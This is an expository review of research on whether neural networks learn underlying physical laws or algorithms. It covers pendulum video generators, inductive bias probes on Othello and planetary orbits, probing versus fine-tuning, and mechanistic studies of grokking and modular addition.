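The researchers first checked that the models were not replaying familiar swings. They made 63 edited versions of 24 unseen cases by halving, switching or stopping the shaking after 6 seconds. Each version matches the original for the first 6 seconds, so a model that ignored the edit would continue the original motion. A model passed if the change in its lamp's motion was positively correlated with the true change and the error was less than half the size of the true change. The most accurate model, Wan, passed 60 of the 63 versions, four others passed between 53 and 63, and SANA passed 27.

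A rough approximation to a pendulum could also pass this test. Li and colleagues therefore split the law into three tiers, each of which requires a more exact version of it:

| Tier | What the video must show | What a simpler rule would show | Size of the effect in training | Models that passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The lamp swings most when the shaking matches its natural period | No resonance | 100% | 6 |
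| 2 | The lamp rises along an arc as it swings | Sideways motion only | 5.8% | 5 |
| 3 | Wide swings take longer than narrow ones | The same period for every swing | 0.74% | 5 |

The sizes are squared displacements, as a percentage of the squared displacement of the swing itself.

For the second tier, a lamp at distance D from the pivot that has moved sideways by x should have risen by

D − √(D² − x²) ≈ x²/2D

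With D = 1 metre and x = 0.2 metres, the rise is 20 millimetres, or about one pixel in these videos. Five models kept the lamp close to the arc. SANA also raised the lamp at the right moments, but the lamp strayed too far from the arc on wider swings.

The third tier exists because sin θ is smaller than θ, so gravity pulls a widely swinging lamp back less strongly than a simple proportional rule would predict. The period is approximately

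T = T₀(1 + θ₀²/16)

where T₀ is the period of a very small swing and θ₀ is the largest angle in radians. Between 10 and 60 degrees, the exact period grows by 7.1 percent. To test this, the researchers showed each model 2 seconds of a correct swing, stopped the shaking, and measured the period of the swing that followed. On a scale where 0 means no lengthening and 1 means the correct lengthening, the five successful models had medians between 0.60 and 1.32. The pass mark was lenient, since a model only had to be closer to the true law than to a constant period.

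A model could have passed by copying the period of the swing it had just seen. To test for this, Li and colleagues also showed the models a false swing that ended in the same frame as the real one but had the same period at every width. A model that copied the false period would not have produced longer periods for wider swings, but the scores fell by only 0.02 to 0.20.

The figure of 0.74 percent understates the effect because it refers to squared distances. In ordinary distance, the effect is about 9 percent of the swing. Most of it comes from the 1 percent of training windows in which the lamp swung beyond 45 degrees, so the training data included a few clear examples. Leaving the effect out would barely have raised the models' average error, but five of the six learned it.

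The study also provides evidence against imitation of the nearest training case. The lamps in training had effective lengths between 0.81 and 1.51 metres, and the researchers tested lengths of 0.70 and 1.76 metres. A model that imitated the nearest case would give the shorter test lamp the period of the shortest training lamp, and the longer one the period of the longest. Wan and two other models always produced periods outside the training range, in the correct direction. The lengths implied by Wan's periods had a median error of at most 6.3 percent, whereas the nearest training lengths were 14 to 17 percent away.

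The two models that generalised worst had the lowest error on ordinary validation cases, about half of Wan's. Both were trained from scratch on the same videos. Their implied lengths extrapolated correctly in only 14 to 18 of 36 tests, compared with all 36 for Wan. When the scene contained three lamps, the two models merged them into one.

The results do not show that video generators follow these laws without extra training. Before that training, none of the six models produced a normal swing in any of 60 test cases. The videos were also simple, with a fixed side view against a black background.

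### A wrong starting state

The model Hunyuan had the second-lowest error, after Wan. But when Li and colleagues gave it a single frame of a lamp held at 60 degrees, the lamp stayed frozen. When they gave it 2 seconds of a true swing that ended in the same position, the lamp swung normally, and wide swings took longer than narrow ones. The network's weights were the same both times, so the frozen lamp does not show that the network had failed to learn the law.

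To continue a swing, a model needs the lamp's position and velocity, and a single frame shows only the position. In training, the lamp always started at rest near its lowest point, so a lamp at rest at 60 degrees was unfamiliar. From 10 or 20 degrees, every model made the lamp swing in at least 78 of 80 trials. From larger angles, only Wan reproduced the third tier when given a single frame, with three of four random seeds.

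Li and colleagues conclude that the other models had learned the law but failed to infer the starting state. This fits the evidence, but a wrong starting position or velocity cannot explain every result. A lamp at 60 degrees cannot stay there, whatever its starting velocity. Given a single frame, three other models mostly produced swings that grew without any shaking, which is also impossible from any starting state. These models may have learned the law only for inputs that look like the middle of a swing, and a test of outputs alone cannot distinguish that from a failure to infer the state.

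Errors also build up when a model passes the state from one window to the next. Giving the models true frames instead of their own output removed 61 to 76 percent of the sideways error after the first window. Making the models start new windows more often raised the damping of Wan's lamp by up to a factor of two, although wide swings still took longer than narrow ones. Part of the damping therefore came from the way the program joined the windows, but someone who measured only the damping might have concluded that the model had learned the wrong physics.

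Supplying true frames can also help show that a model has failed to learn something. In a further experiment, Li and colleagues trained Wan on videos of a block that rocks on the floor and loses speed at each impact. In the generated videos, the block lost only about 31 percent as much speed as it should have, and supplying true frames did not raise this to half. Compressing and restoring the true videos preserved the speed loss, so the video compression was not the cause. The model had probably not learned the impact properly.

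These experiments suggest how to investigate a wrong output:

| Possible cause | How to test for it |
|---|---|
| The model has not learned the law | Supply the correct state, then compare the output with the law and with the most likely simpler rule |
| The model uses the wrong value of a parameter, such as length or gravity | Fit the law to the output with that parameter left free |
| The model starts from the wrong state | Show it several correct frames instead of one |
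| The model passes the state on inaccurately | Replace its intermediate outputs with true ones, or change how often it starts a new window |

A docking program's score is based on physics, so the program does not have to learn the law from examples. Yet when Škrinjar and colleagues gave their docking program protein shapes predicted by AlphaFold 3, it also did worse on unfamiliar complexes. It had done well on the same complexes with the true shapes, so errors in the predicted shapes caused these failures.

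The overlapping atoms in the blocked pockets are errors whatever shape the protein takes, because atoms cannot overlap. But Masters and colleagues suggest that the generation process may have ended before the models could resolve the overlaps, which would be a failure of propagation. Running the models with more denoising steps would help test this. The researchers did run RoseTTAFold All-Atom on MEK1 with more processing cycles, and its predictions did not improve.

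## Tests by what a model learns next

Another test, for the learning sense of "internalised", is to train a network a little further on a new task and see how it generalises from a few examples. Suppose a network has learned to compute x² + y² and is then trained to output 1 at the point (1, 1) and 0 at the origin. If it represents points by their distance from the origin, it should also output 1 at (√2, 0), which is as far out as (1, 1). A network that relies on the shortcut 2xy should output 0 there, because 2xy is 0 both at (√2, 0) and at the origin.

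### Respecting and distinguishing states

Vafa and colleagues developed this idea into a method they call an inductive bias probe. The tester first names a state, meaning the facts about an input that determine everything the true rules have to say about it. In a board game the state is the board, and different sequences of moves can lead to the same one. The tester then makes many small datasets whose labels depend only on the state, fine-tunes a fresh copy of the network on each, and compares the copies' predictions on other inputs. With labels of 0 and 1, there are two scores:

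R-IB = E[ 1(m(x) = m(x′)) | φ(x) = φ(x′) ]

D-IB = 1 − E[ 1(m(x) = m(x′)) | φ(x) ≠ φ(x′) ]

Here φ(x) is the state of input x, m is the network after fine-tuning, and 1(…) equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. E is the average over all the small datasets and pairs of inputs that meet the condition after the bar. R-IB measures whether the network treats inputs in the same state alike, and D-IB measures whether it distinguishes different states.

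For example, take a row of five positions and an input that lists moves to the right (R) or left (L), starting from position 1. In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?*, Keyon Vafa compares this to a frog jumping between lily pads. The sequences R and RRL both end at position 2, and RR and RRRL both end at position 3. If a coin toss labels each position in each small dataset, the scores on these four sequences are:

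| What the network's predictions depend on | R-IB | D-IB |
|---|---|---|
| The position | 1 | 0.5 |
| Nothing (the same answer for every sequence) | 1 | 0 |
| A separate coin toss for each sequence | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Only the last move | 0.5 | 0.25 |

A perfect network has a D-IB of 0.5 because two positions get the same label half the time by chance. A network that gives every input the same answer has a perfect R-IB, and one that answers at random has a perfect D-IB, so a tester needs both. Vafa and colleagues rescale both scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

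### Positions on a line and Othello boards

They applied the method to the row of positions, with "stay" as a third possible move, and to the board game Othello. They first trained several kinds of network to predict the next move, then fine-tuned each on 100 datasets of 100 examples. For comparison, they fine-tuned networks with random starting weights on the same datasets. The table includes an LSTM and Mamba, which read a sequence one step at a time and carry a summary forward, and a transformer, which has direct access to every earlier move.

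| Network | Trained on next moves first? | R-IB, five positions | D-IB, five positions | R-IB, Othello | D-IB, Othello |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | No | 0.46 | 0.72 | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| LSTM | Yes | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Mamba | No | 0.26 | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.93 |
| Mamba | Yes | 0.57 | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| Transformer | No | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Transformer | Yes | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |

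All the networks did well when the row had only two positions, and worse as the number grew to five. The transformer did worst throughout, perhaps because it can recompute information from the full list of moves, which makes keeping track of the position less necessary.

The trained networks had all passed an easier test, which checks whether the move a network gives the highest probability is legal. That move was legal every time on the row and at least 99 percent of the time in Othello. Passing on the row shows very little, because "stay" is always legal there and a network that always predicted it would pass.

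Vafa and colleagues suggest that the networks group states by their legal next moves. On the row, positions 2, 3 and 4 all allow the same three moves. In Othello, many different boards have the same set of legal moves, and training a network to predict the next move puts little pressure on it to tell them apart. To test whether the networks group states this way, the researchers computed the D-IB separately for pairs of states with the same legal moves and pairs with different ones. On Othello, the transformer scored 0.46 for pairs with the same legal moves and 0.63 for pairs with different ones, so it was worse at telling boards apart when they allowed the same moves. The gap was statistically significant for every network in both settings. When the researchers fine-tuned a Mamba network to output the whole board, it often got discs wrong, but the incorrect board still frequently had the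 right set of legal moves.

The Othello scores are hard to interpret. Training the transformer to predict next moves left its R-IB unchanged and lowered its D-IB, but made it much better at learning other facts about the board. Its accuracy at predicting which colour had more discs rose from 75.4 to 95.6 percent. Across networks, Vafa and colleagues report correlations of 0.46 to 0.97 between such results and a ratio of the two scores, without saying whether the correlations are positive or negative. A simple recurrent network had a higher D-IB (0.80) than the transformer and a slightly lower R-IB (0.63), but reached only 79.2 percent on the same task.

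The scores also depend on how much fine-tuning the tester does. With 10 examples per dataset, the transformer's R-IB was 0.86 and its D-IB was 0.36. With 500 examples, its R-IB was 0.58 and its D-IB was 0.85. Comparisons between networks are therefore fair only if the fine-tuning procedure is the same.

### Planetary orbits

In the paper's best-known experiment, which concerns gravity, Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million solar systems with up to ten planets each and trained a 109-million-parameter transformer on the resulting 20 billion tokens. Each token represented a coordinate as one of 7,000 bins covering −50 to 50 astronomical units (AU, the distance from the Earth to the Sun). Successive positions were one week apart in half the sequences and six months apart in the other half.

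The transformer predicted orbits in new solar systems with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always predicting the average. For predictions one step ahead, simply repeating the planet's last position gave a mean squared error about 6,000 times larger than the transformer's.

The state here is six numbers: the two masses, and the planet's position and velocity relative to the star. Since these vary continuously, the researchers replaced the yes-or-no comparison with a distance. They fine-tuned the transformer on 100 small datasets in which the label was a weighted sum of the six numbers, and measured how far apart its predictions were for pairs of inputs. They compared these distances with those of an "oracle", a simple model that receives the true state. The two sets of distances matched poorly, and the transformer often made similar predictions for very different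 states and different predictions for similar ones.

The researchers next fine-tuned the transformer to predict the force on each planet, which Newton's law gives as

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the star, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. For the planets of our own solar system, they supplied the correct force at 1 percent of the positions, and the predictions at the other positions were poor. They also fine-tuned it on the size of the force in 10,000 simulated systems, then used symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers. They ran the search on five samples of the predictions and got five different formulas, including

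F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)),  F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁),  F ∝ cos(cos(e^m₂))

The same search on the oracle's predictions found Newton's law all five times. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer behaves as if it used a different law for each sample.

The results clearly show that the predictions did not follow Newton's law, but the five formulas are weak evidence for five laws. Three of them do not contain the distance. The simulated planets had masses of at most 0.001 times the Sun's, so if m₁ is in solar masses, the formula cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) is practically constant, always between 0.540302 and 0.540305. A search that finds no pattern in a set of predictions will still return some formula, probably a different one each time.

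The researchers also tested three 2025 language models (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) without fine-tuning them. Each prompt contained 450 positions of a planet and the size of the force at 10 of them, without labelling those 10 values as forces. The models' estimates for the other positions were mostly poor.

### Whether an orbit reveals the planet's mass

The transformer could predict the size of the force only if it could infer the planet's mass. But a planet's acceleration towards its star is Gm₂/r², which does not depend on the planet's own mass. So a heavy planet and a light one on the same orbit move almost identically, although the forces on them may differ by a factor of 10,000.

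The planet's mass does have a small effect, because the planet also pulls on the star. The paper does not estimate this effect, but a star circles the common centre of mass at a distance of about r·m₁/m₂, which is 0.005 AU for Jupiter and the Sun and 0.000003 AU for the Earth and the Sun. Each bin is 0.014 AU wide, so only the heaviest and most distant planets would move their star by a whole bin. The simulation also left out the planets' pull on one another, which might otherwise have revealed their masses. For most planets, the recorded path therefore contains almost no information about the planet's mass. The oracle received the mass directly, so the comparison in the force-size test was uneven.

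Vafa and colleagues took three steps that reduce this problem. In the solar-system test, they divided the forces on each planet by the largest of them, which cancels the planet's mass. In the force-size test, they included two labelled positions from every test orbit in the fine-tuning data. In principle this reveals the product of the masses for that orbit, though the network would have to store a separate value for each of 1,000 orbits. They also repeated the experiment with pairs of bodies of similar mass, where the mass ratio can be inferred from how far each body moves. This experiment also produced an incorrect formula, F ∝ m₁/e^r.

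The repeat is less conclusive than it seems. The two bodies had masses between 0.0001 and 0.01 times the Sun's, so they moved slowly. A typical pair 10 AU apart would take about 300 years to orbit once, but 1,000 weekly positions cover only 19 years.

The solar-system test is the strongest evidence that something went wrong. The missing mass cannot explain that failure, and the task did not require Newton's law. The oracle averaged the forces at the two labelled points with the most similar states, which amounts to interpolating along each orbit. A network that can predict the planets' positions accurately should be able to do the same, unless the fine-tuning itself interfered.

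### Whether fine-tuning destroys what it tests

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, argue that it did interfere. They repeated the planetary experiment and compared fine-tuning with linear probes, which leave the network unchanged. The table gives the correlation between the predicted and true forces on 50 test sets that differed from the training data:

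| Method | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Linear probe on the network's activations | 0.91 |
| Linear probe on the raw inputs | 0.45 |
| Fine-tuning of the last layer | 0.65 |
| Fine-tuning of all the weights | 0.05 |

Fine-tuning changed the deeper layers most. Among the neurons that changed most, the best correlation with the planet's speed or its distance from the star fell by about 0.15, while the correlation with mass stayed the same. Internò and colleagues call this erasure, but a drop of 0.15 is better described as weakening. They blame the narrow fine-tuning data, in which every star had the mass of the Sun. That explanation fits the solar-system test, but Vafa and colleagues report using stars of 0.5 to 5 solar masses in their larger force-size test. The probe also appears to have learned from 10,000 systems that were more varied, so the gap between 0.91 and 0.05 may partly reflect the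 probe's better data.

It is also doubtful that the probe found Newton's law. The best formula from its predictions was 0.1/r² plus a term made of sines, and its first term lacks the masses that Newton's law requires. A simpler formula from the same search was 1/(1/r + 1.16), which makes the force grow with distance. On the real solar system, the probe's correlation for Venus was only about 0.4, and its average error for Uranus was about 70 percent.

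Fine-tuning can also make a network look better than it is. Internò and colleagues tested networks that simulate exploding stars poorly. A linear probe for the gas's internal energy had an average error of 140 percent, as expected from a poor simulator. After full fine-tuning, the error was 18 percent because the network had learned the new task from the fine-tuning data. A tester can check for this by fine-tuning an untrained network on the same data, as Vafa and colleagues did for Othello and the row of positions.

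The planetary result would still matter even if fine-tuning did damage the network, because people usually adapt a pretrained network to a new task by fine-tuning it. If ordinary fine-tuning on forces weakens the network's representation of distance, the network does not use what it learned about orbits to learn about forces, even though a probe could have read the distance beforehand.

### Coordinates cut into bins

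In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) trace the failure to how the transformer received its data. Each of the 7,000 bins has its own embedding, a list of 768 numbers that starts out random. Before training, the embeddings of neighbouring bins are therefore no more alike than those of distant bins, and the network has to learn from the data which bins are close together.

The researchers examined the trained network that Vafa and colleagues had published. A linear probe recovered a coordinate from its embedding with an R² of about 0.86. When they plotted a circular orbit using the probe's coordinates, it broke up into four fuzzy clouds. In small experiments on one-dimensional waves, the quality of the map followed the formula

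1 − R² ≈ 0.52 V^1.33 / D^1.15

where V is the number of bins and D is the number of training tokens. Doubling the number of bins therefore takes about 2.2 times as much data to get an equally good map.

Liu and colleagues call the poor map a "deal breaker", since a network cannot compute a force that depends on distance without information about where things are. But the network must have had fairly precise information about locations, because its typical one-step error was only about one-eightieth of the distance the planet moved in that step. That would be impossible if it could not distinguish nearby positions. Its later layers can probably recover the locations from the embeddings nonlinearly, a possibility the researchers acknowledge.

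A more basic problem, which neither paper discusses, is that the bins are too coarse for a network to measure most planets' acceleration from a few successive positions in the weekly sequences. Gravity shows up in the data as the change in a planet's step from one interval to the next. At weekly intervals, this change is 0.0145 AU for the Earth, or about one bin, and 0.0005 AU for Jupiter, or less than one-twentieth of a bin. The network has to combine many positions, and fitting a curve to the orbit is a natural way to do that. The six-month sequences do not have this problem for the outer planets, since Jupiter's step then changes by about 25 bins.

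### Ellipses and forces

Liu and colleagues removed the bins and trained small transformers on exact coordinates. Each orbit had one planet and 100 positions, at intervals of 0.2 in units where GM, the star's mass times the gravitational constant, is always 1. At first, when the network continued from its own output, its predictions quickly went wrong, and some predicted orbits had the planet falling into the star or flying away. Adding random noise to the input positions during training taught the network to correct small errors. With a well-chosen amount of noise, networks trained on exact coordinates predicted more accurately than those trained on bins, whatever the amount of data.

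The researchers then varied the context, the number of past positions the network could use. Johannes Kepler described orbits as ellipses decades before Isaac Newton explained them by a force, so a network might predict the next position in either way. It could fit an ellipse to the past positions and continue along it, or it could compute the force and update the motion. Linear probes for the quantities that each method needs gave these results:

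| Context | R² for the force | R² for the ellipse's size, shape and direction |
|---|---|---|
| 2 positions | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 positions | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

Intermediate context lengths gave intermediate results. Liu and colleagues conclude that a transformer becomes Newton-like with a short context and Kepler-like with a long one. In the conference abstract of *From Kepler to Newton*, they write that the correct model is "impossible to learn" without suitable inductive biases.

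The Kepler-like network predicted better, especially many steps ahead. The researchers attribute this to its resistance to noise, and a simple calculation supports that explanation. If rₙ is the latest position, the simplest prediction from two positions is 2rₙ − rₙ₋₁, plus a correction for gravity. Independent errors of size δ in the two positions produce an error of √5 δ, or about 2.2δ, in the prediction, and this happens again at every step. A network that fits a curve to 100 positions can average out most of the noise. Someone who compared only the prediction errors would therefore prefer the network that does not compute forces. Liu's *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?* treats the failure to compute forces as no great fault, since people can predict where a ball will land by extending a curve, without solving Newton's equations.

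The two-position network can also predict the third position only because GM is the same in every orbit. Two positions are enough to work out how fast the planet is moving, but not how strongly the star pulls. In the data of Vafa and colleagues, stars differ in mass by up to a factor of ten, so a network would need at least three exact positions, and many more if the positions were binned. The short context therefore works as a remedy in the simplified problem but could not be applied unchanged to the original one.

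### Why a probe can find a force

A linear probe may find the force in any network that predicts accurately, however the network does it. The acceleration is approximately

a ≈ (rₙ₊₁ − 2rₙ + rₙ₋₁) / Δt²

where Δt is the time between positions. This is a weighted sum of three positions. The network receives two of them and has to produce the third. If all three are linearly readable from its activations, then so is the acceleration, and the force is just the acceleration times the planet's mass.

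For example, a planet on a circle of radius 1 might pass through (0.980, −0.199), (1, 0) and (0.980, 0.199). With Δt = 0.2, the formula gives an acceleration of (−0.997, 0), while the true value is (−1, 0). The approximation is good for most nearly circular orbits in this dataset. It fails when a planet on a long, narrow orbit passes close to the star, because the planet then moves too far in one step.

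Liu and colleagues do not discuss this explanation, and it accounts for only part of their result. They also probed for the size of the force, which is not a weighted sum of positions, so the two-position network must have computed some nonlinear function of them. However, it needed to do that anyway to predict the next position. They report neither the natural control, which is a linear probe on the last three true positions, nor a probe on an untrained network. Internò and colleagues did test a probe on the raw inputs, but their description of the method suggests that it received only the current position, in which case it could not have calculated the acceleration.

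A quantity can also be readable from activations without contributing to the answer. Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, showed this with arithmetic, where the steps of a possible calculation are known exactly. They trained transformers to find a digit of a number N written in base B. The position of the digit is D, counting from 0 on the right, and the answer is

⌊N / B^D⌋ mod B

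where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down and "mod B" means the remainder after dividing by B. For example, 255 in base 16 consists of two digits that both equal 15. The transformers gave the right answer for 99.83 percent of new combinations of N and B.

The formula suggests that the network first computes B^D and then N/B^D. Linear probes found both quantities where the network processes D, with an R² of 1.00 for B^D and 0.96 for N/B^D. The raw inputs could not explain these scores, since a linear model of N, B and D reached only 0.25 and 0.50. But probes on untrained networks did nearly as well in some cases. A large network with random weights computes many nonlinear combinations of its inputs, and a probe can combine these into a good estimate.

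Darade and Thorat then replaced the information that passes from this place to the output with the corresponding information from another example. If that information included N/B^D, swapping in an example with a different N or B should have changed the answer, but it never did. When only D differed, the network gave the other example's answer 99.84 percent of the time. The output therefore used only D from this place, even though a probe could read N/B^D there almost perfectly. The experiment covers one route through the network, but a wider search also suggested that N, B and D mostly reach the output separately and combine there.

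Nobody has reported the same kind of replacement for the planetary networks in these papers, so we don't know whether the two-position network uses the force to predict the next position. The R² of 0.999 for the force shows only that the force is easy to read from the network.

### Changing the force law

Calling one network a physicist and the other a curve-fitter, as Liu and colleagues do, also undervalues the ellipse. Under inverse-square gravity, an orbit's size, shape and direction never change, so they are conserved quantities. With GM = 1, an ellipse whose half-length is a and half-width is b gives the planet's energy and angular momentum per unit of mass:

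energy = −1/(2a),  angular momentum = b/√a

The ellipse stays fixed while the force changes from moment to moment, so a network that infers the ellipse from its context has found the invariants of the motion. A network can find an invariant and still make predictions that violate it. Liu (2026), in *Physics 2*, suggests that a transformer trained on circular motion inferred the conserved radius from its context but could not sustain the motion over long sequences.

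The two descriptions agree on every orbit in the training data and separate only if the law changes. Suppose the force falls off as 1/r^2.1 instead of 1/r². Energy and angular momentum are still conserved, but the orbit is no longer a closed ellipse. For a nearly circular orbit under a force proportional to 1/rⁿ, the planet returns to its closest point after turning through

360° / √(3 − n)

The angle between successive closest approaches is 360 degrees for n = 2 and 379.5 degrees for n = 2.1, so the closest point moves forward by 19.5 degrees on every orbit. The direction of the ellipse is conserved only under the original law, n = 2.

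Liu and colleagues speculate that a network that has learned the mechanism would generalise far outside its training data, but they do not test this. Showing both networks an orbit under the new law would not be enough to test it. The Kepler-like network would continue a fixed ellipse, and the Newton-like network would also produce one by applying the inverse-square force it had learned, starting from the last two positions. Both would be wrong because neither has been trained on the new law.

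Fine-tuning both networks on a few orbits under the new law would be more informative. A network that computes the force as a separate step could adapt by changing only how that force depends on distance. It should then need few examples and also predict orbits of other shapes within the same range of distances. A network that fits ellipses would have to learn a new family of curves, and would probably do badly on shapes missing from the fine-tuning data. The comparison is fair only if both networks have the same context length, because a network limited to two positions cannot fit a long curve whatever it has learned. Fine-tuning an untrained network on the same orbits would show how much a network can learn from them alone.

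## Evidence from the network's internal computation

The linear probes in the planetary experiments left open whether the networks use the quantities the probes found. A full account of a network's mechanism would settle this. It could also explain why the network should get untested inputs right, or where it should fail, whereas a behavioural test covers only the inputs that someone tries.

Researchers have come closest to a full account of a network's computation for modular addition, in which the count returns to zero on reaching a fixed number P. Clocks use P = 12, so 10 + 3 gives 1. The answer is invariant to adding k to one number and subtracting k from the other.

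### Grokking

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer on addition modulo 113. The training set contained 30 percent of the 113² = 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. The network soon got every training pair right but did badly on the others. Its accuracy on unseen pairs rose sharply to almost 100 percent only after about 10,000 passes through the data. Researchers call this delayed generalisation "grokking".

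The effect occurred only with weight decay, which steadily shrinks all the weights during training, or another method of discouraging overfitting. With enough training data, the delay disappeared.

### Adding numbers on a circle

Nanda and colleagues found that the trained network places the numbers on circles and adds them as angles. For a frequency k, let w = 2πk/P. The network represents a by cos(wa) and sin(wa), does the same for b, and combines them using

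cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

and the matching formula for the sine. It then gives each candidate answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct.

For example, take 5 + 4 modulo 7 with k = 1, so that each step around the circle is 51.4 degrees. The two angles are 257.1 and 205.7 degrees. They add up to 462.9 degrees, which is a full turn plus 102.9 degrees, or two steps. The answer is therefore 2. The table shows the scores, first for this frequency alone and then with the scores for k = 2 added:

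| Candidate answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| k = 1 and k = 2 | −1.12 | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 |

Adding the second frequency increases the right answer's lead over the best wrong answer from 0.38 to 1.60. Extra frequencies matter more when P is larger. With P = 113, the best wrong answer at any single frequency scores 0.998, compared with 1 for the right answer, so a little noise could change the result. The trained network used five frequencies.

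The scores depend on a and b only through their sum, so this algorithm respects the invariant on every pair, including pairs left out of training. The account also predicts that the network will get sums wrong when they include a number that never appeared in training, even though it has a general algorithm for the other numbers. Each number has its own embedding, which training has to move to the right place on each circle, and nothing would put an unseen number's embedding there.

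*A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports grokking and the same trigonometric formulas in a diffusion model that adds numbers shown as images. *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) proposes restricting the architecture so that the network can't memorise the pairs.

### Removing parts of the computation

Periodic patterns in the weights first suggested this algorithm. To check that the network relies on it, Nanda and colleagues replaced or removed parts of the computation and measured the loss, which was 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ for the intact network:

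| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| Replace the activations of 433 of the 512 neurons with trigonometric formulas | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Remove everything from the output scores except the five frequencies | 0.7 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the ten directions in the neurons' activations that carry the five sines and cosines | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Remove only those ten directions | 5.27 |

Guessing uniformly among the 113 answers would give a loss of ln 113 = 4.73, so the network did worse than guessing without the ten directions. Removing almost everything else improved its performance. This is much stronger evidence than a probe could provide, because the account predicted which removals would do damage.

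Nanda and colleagues used the same method to study what happened before the sudden improvement. They took networks from different points in training and either kept only the five frequencies or removed them. Up to about pass 1,400, the network was memorising the training pairs. From then until about pass 9,400, it relied increasingly on the five frequencies, while its loss on unseen pairs stayed flat. Weight decay then removed the memorised answers, and the loss on unseen pairs fell. A behavioural test at pass 9,000 would have missed an algorithm that was already largely in place. However, the researchers could not have used this method to predict the improvement, because they had to examine the finished network to learn which frequencies to look for.

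### The clock and the pizza

*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) argues that networks with perfect accuracy can use different algorithms for this task. It calls the method above the "clock". In the alternative, the "pizza", the network takes the midpoint of the two points on the circle instead of adding their angles.

For 5 + 4 modulo 7, the midpoint lies at 231.4 degrees. For 1 + 1, which has the same answer, it lies at 51.4 degrees, exactly opposite. The network therefore has to treat opposite directions alike, which it can do by taking absolute values. ReLU makes this easy, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), whereas the clock has to multiply its inputs. The resulting score is

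|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor is the distance of the midpoint from the centre. It makes the score of the right answer depend on which pair produced it:

| Score of the right answer, 2 | 1 + 1 | 5 + 4 | 0 + 2 | 6 + 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clock, any frequency | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Pizza, k = 1 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.62 | 0.22 |
| Pizza, k = 2 | 1 | 0.62 | 0.22 | 0.90 |

The pizza algorithm's answers satisfy the invariant, but its scores do not. The algorithm is weakest when the two numbers are almost opposite each other on the circle. A second frequency helps because it arranges the numbers differently.

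Zhong and colleagues compared an ordinary transformer with one whose attention weights were fixed and equal. Both added correctly modulo 59. When they reduced the second network to a single circle, the pizza formula explained 99 percent of the variation in its scores, and the clock formula explained 75 percent. With three circles, the ordinary transformer still got every sum right, and the second network got 91.4 percent right.

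Many networks fitted neither description. Across a range of settings, only 34 percent of the one-layer transformers that reached 100 percent validation accuracy arranged the numbers in clean circles. Among transformers with two to four layers that reached the same accuracy, 6 to 12 percent did. Some of the others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues left detailed analysis of those algorithms for later.

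Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, dispute that the clock and the pizza are different algorithms. They found that in Zhong and colleagues' published clock and pizza networks, the inputs to the first layer of neurons had almost the same geometry, the sum of two points on a circle, as in the pizza. They found the same pattern in hundreds of newly trained networks and concluded that the clock does not arise naturally in practice. Their strongest evidence concerns this early stage of the computation. It does not remove the difference Zhong and colleagues measured at the output, where the scores depended strongly on a − b in one network and only weakly in the other.

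The phrase "the rule that a network has learned" is therefore ambiguous. Networks that get every possible pair right all compute the same function, but experts can still disagree about how many algorithms they use. The algorithm matters when something disturbs the network. Zhong and colleagues reduced the pizza network and the clock network to one circle each. The pizza network's accuracy then fell to zero for particular values of a − b, while the clock network's accuracy did not depend on a − b, a difference that no test of the intact networks' answers could have revealed.

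### Turning a mechanism into a proof

Anyone can check all 12,769 pairs for modular addition, so knowing a network's mechanism is more useful when there are too many inputs to check. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used the mechanism to prove how accurate a network is with far less computation than running every input. They trained 151 transformers, each with a single attention operation, to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The transformers' average accuracy was 99.92 percent.

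The networks gave larger numbers more attention, by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of 1, and then copied whatever they attended to. The 10 got about 80 percent of the attention in the input 10, 8, 8, 8, but only 53 percent in 10, 9, 9, 9.

Because attention takes a weighted average, a proof only has to check a limited set of difficult inputs. For a given largest number and last number, the worst case fills the remaining places with copies of whichever number pushes the network most towards a wrong answer. These inputs contain at most three different numbers, and if the network is right on all of them, it is also right on every mixture of them. A still shorter proof considers the numbers only two at a time and assumes that the separate parts of the computation combine in the worst possible way.

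| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy (%) | Arithmetic operations |
|---|---|---|
| Run all 16.8 million inputs | 99.92 | 2⁴⁷ |
| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | 95.3 | 2²⁵ |
| Check numbers two at a time | 70.2 | 2²¹ |

The second proof takes about four million times less computation than the first, and the difference grows with the length of the input. Going from four numbers to ten would multiply the number of possible inputs by about 69 billion but the computation in the second proof by only about six, though the guarantee might be weaker.

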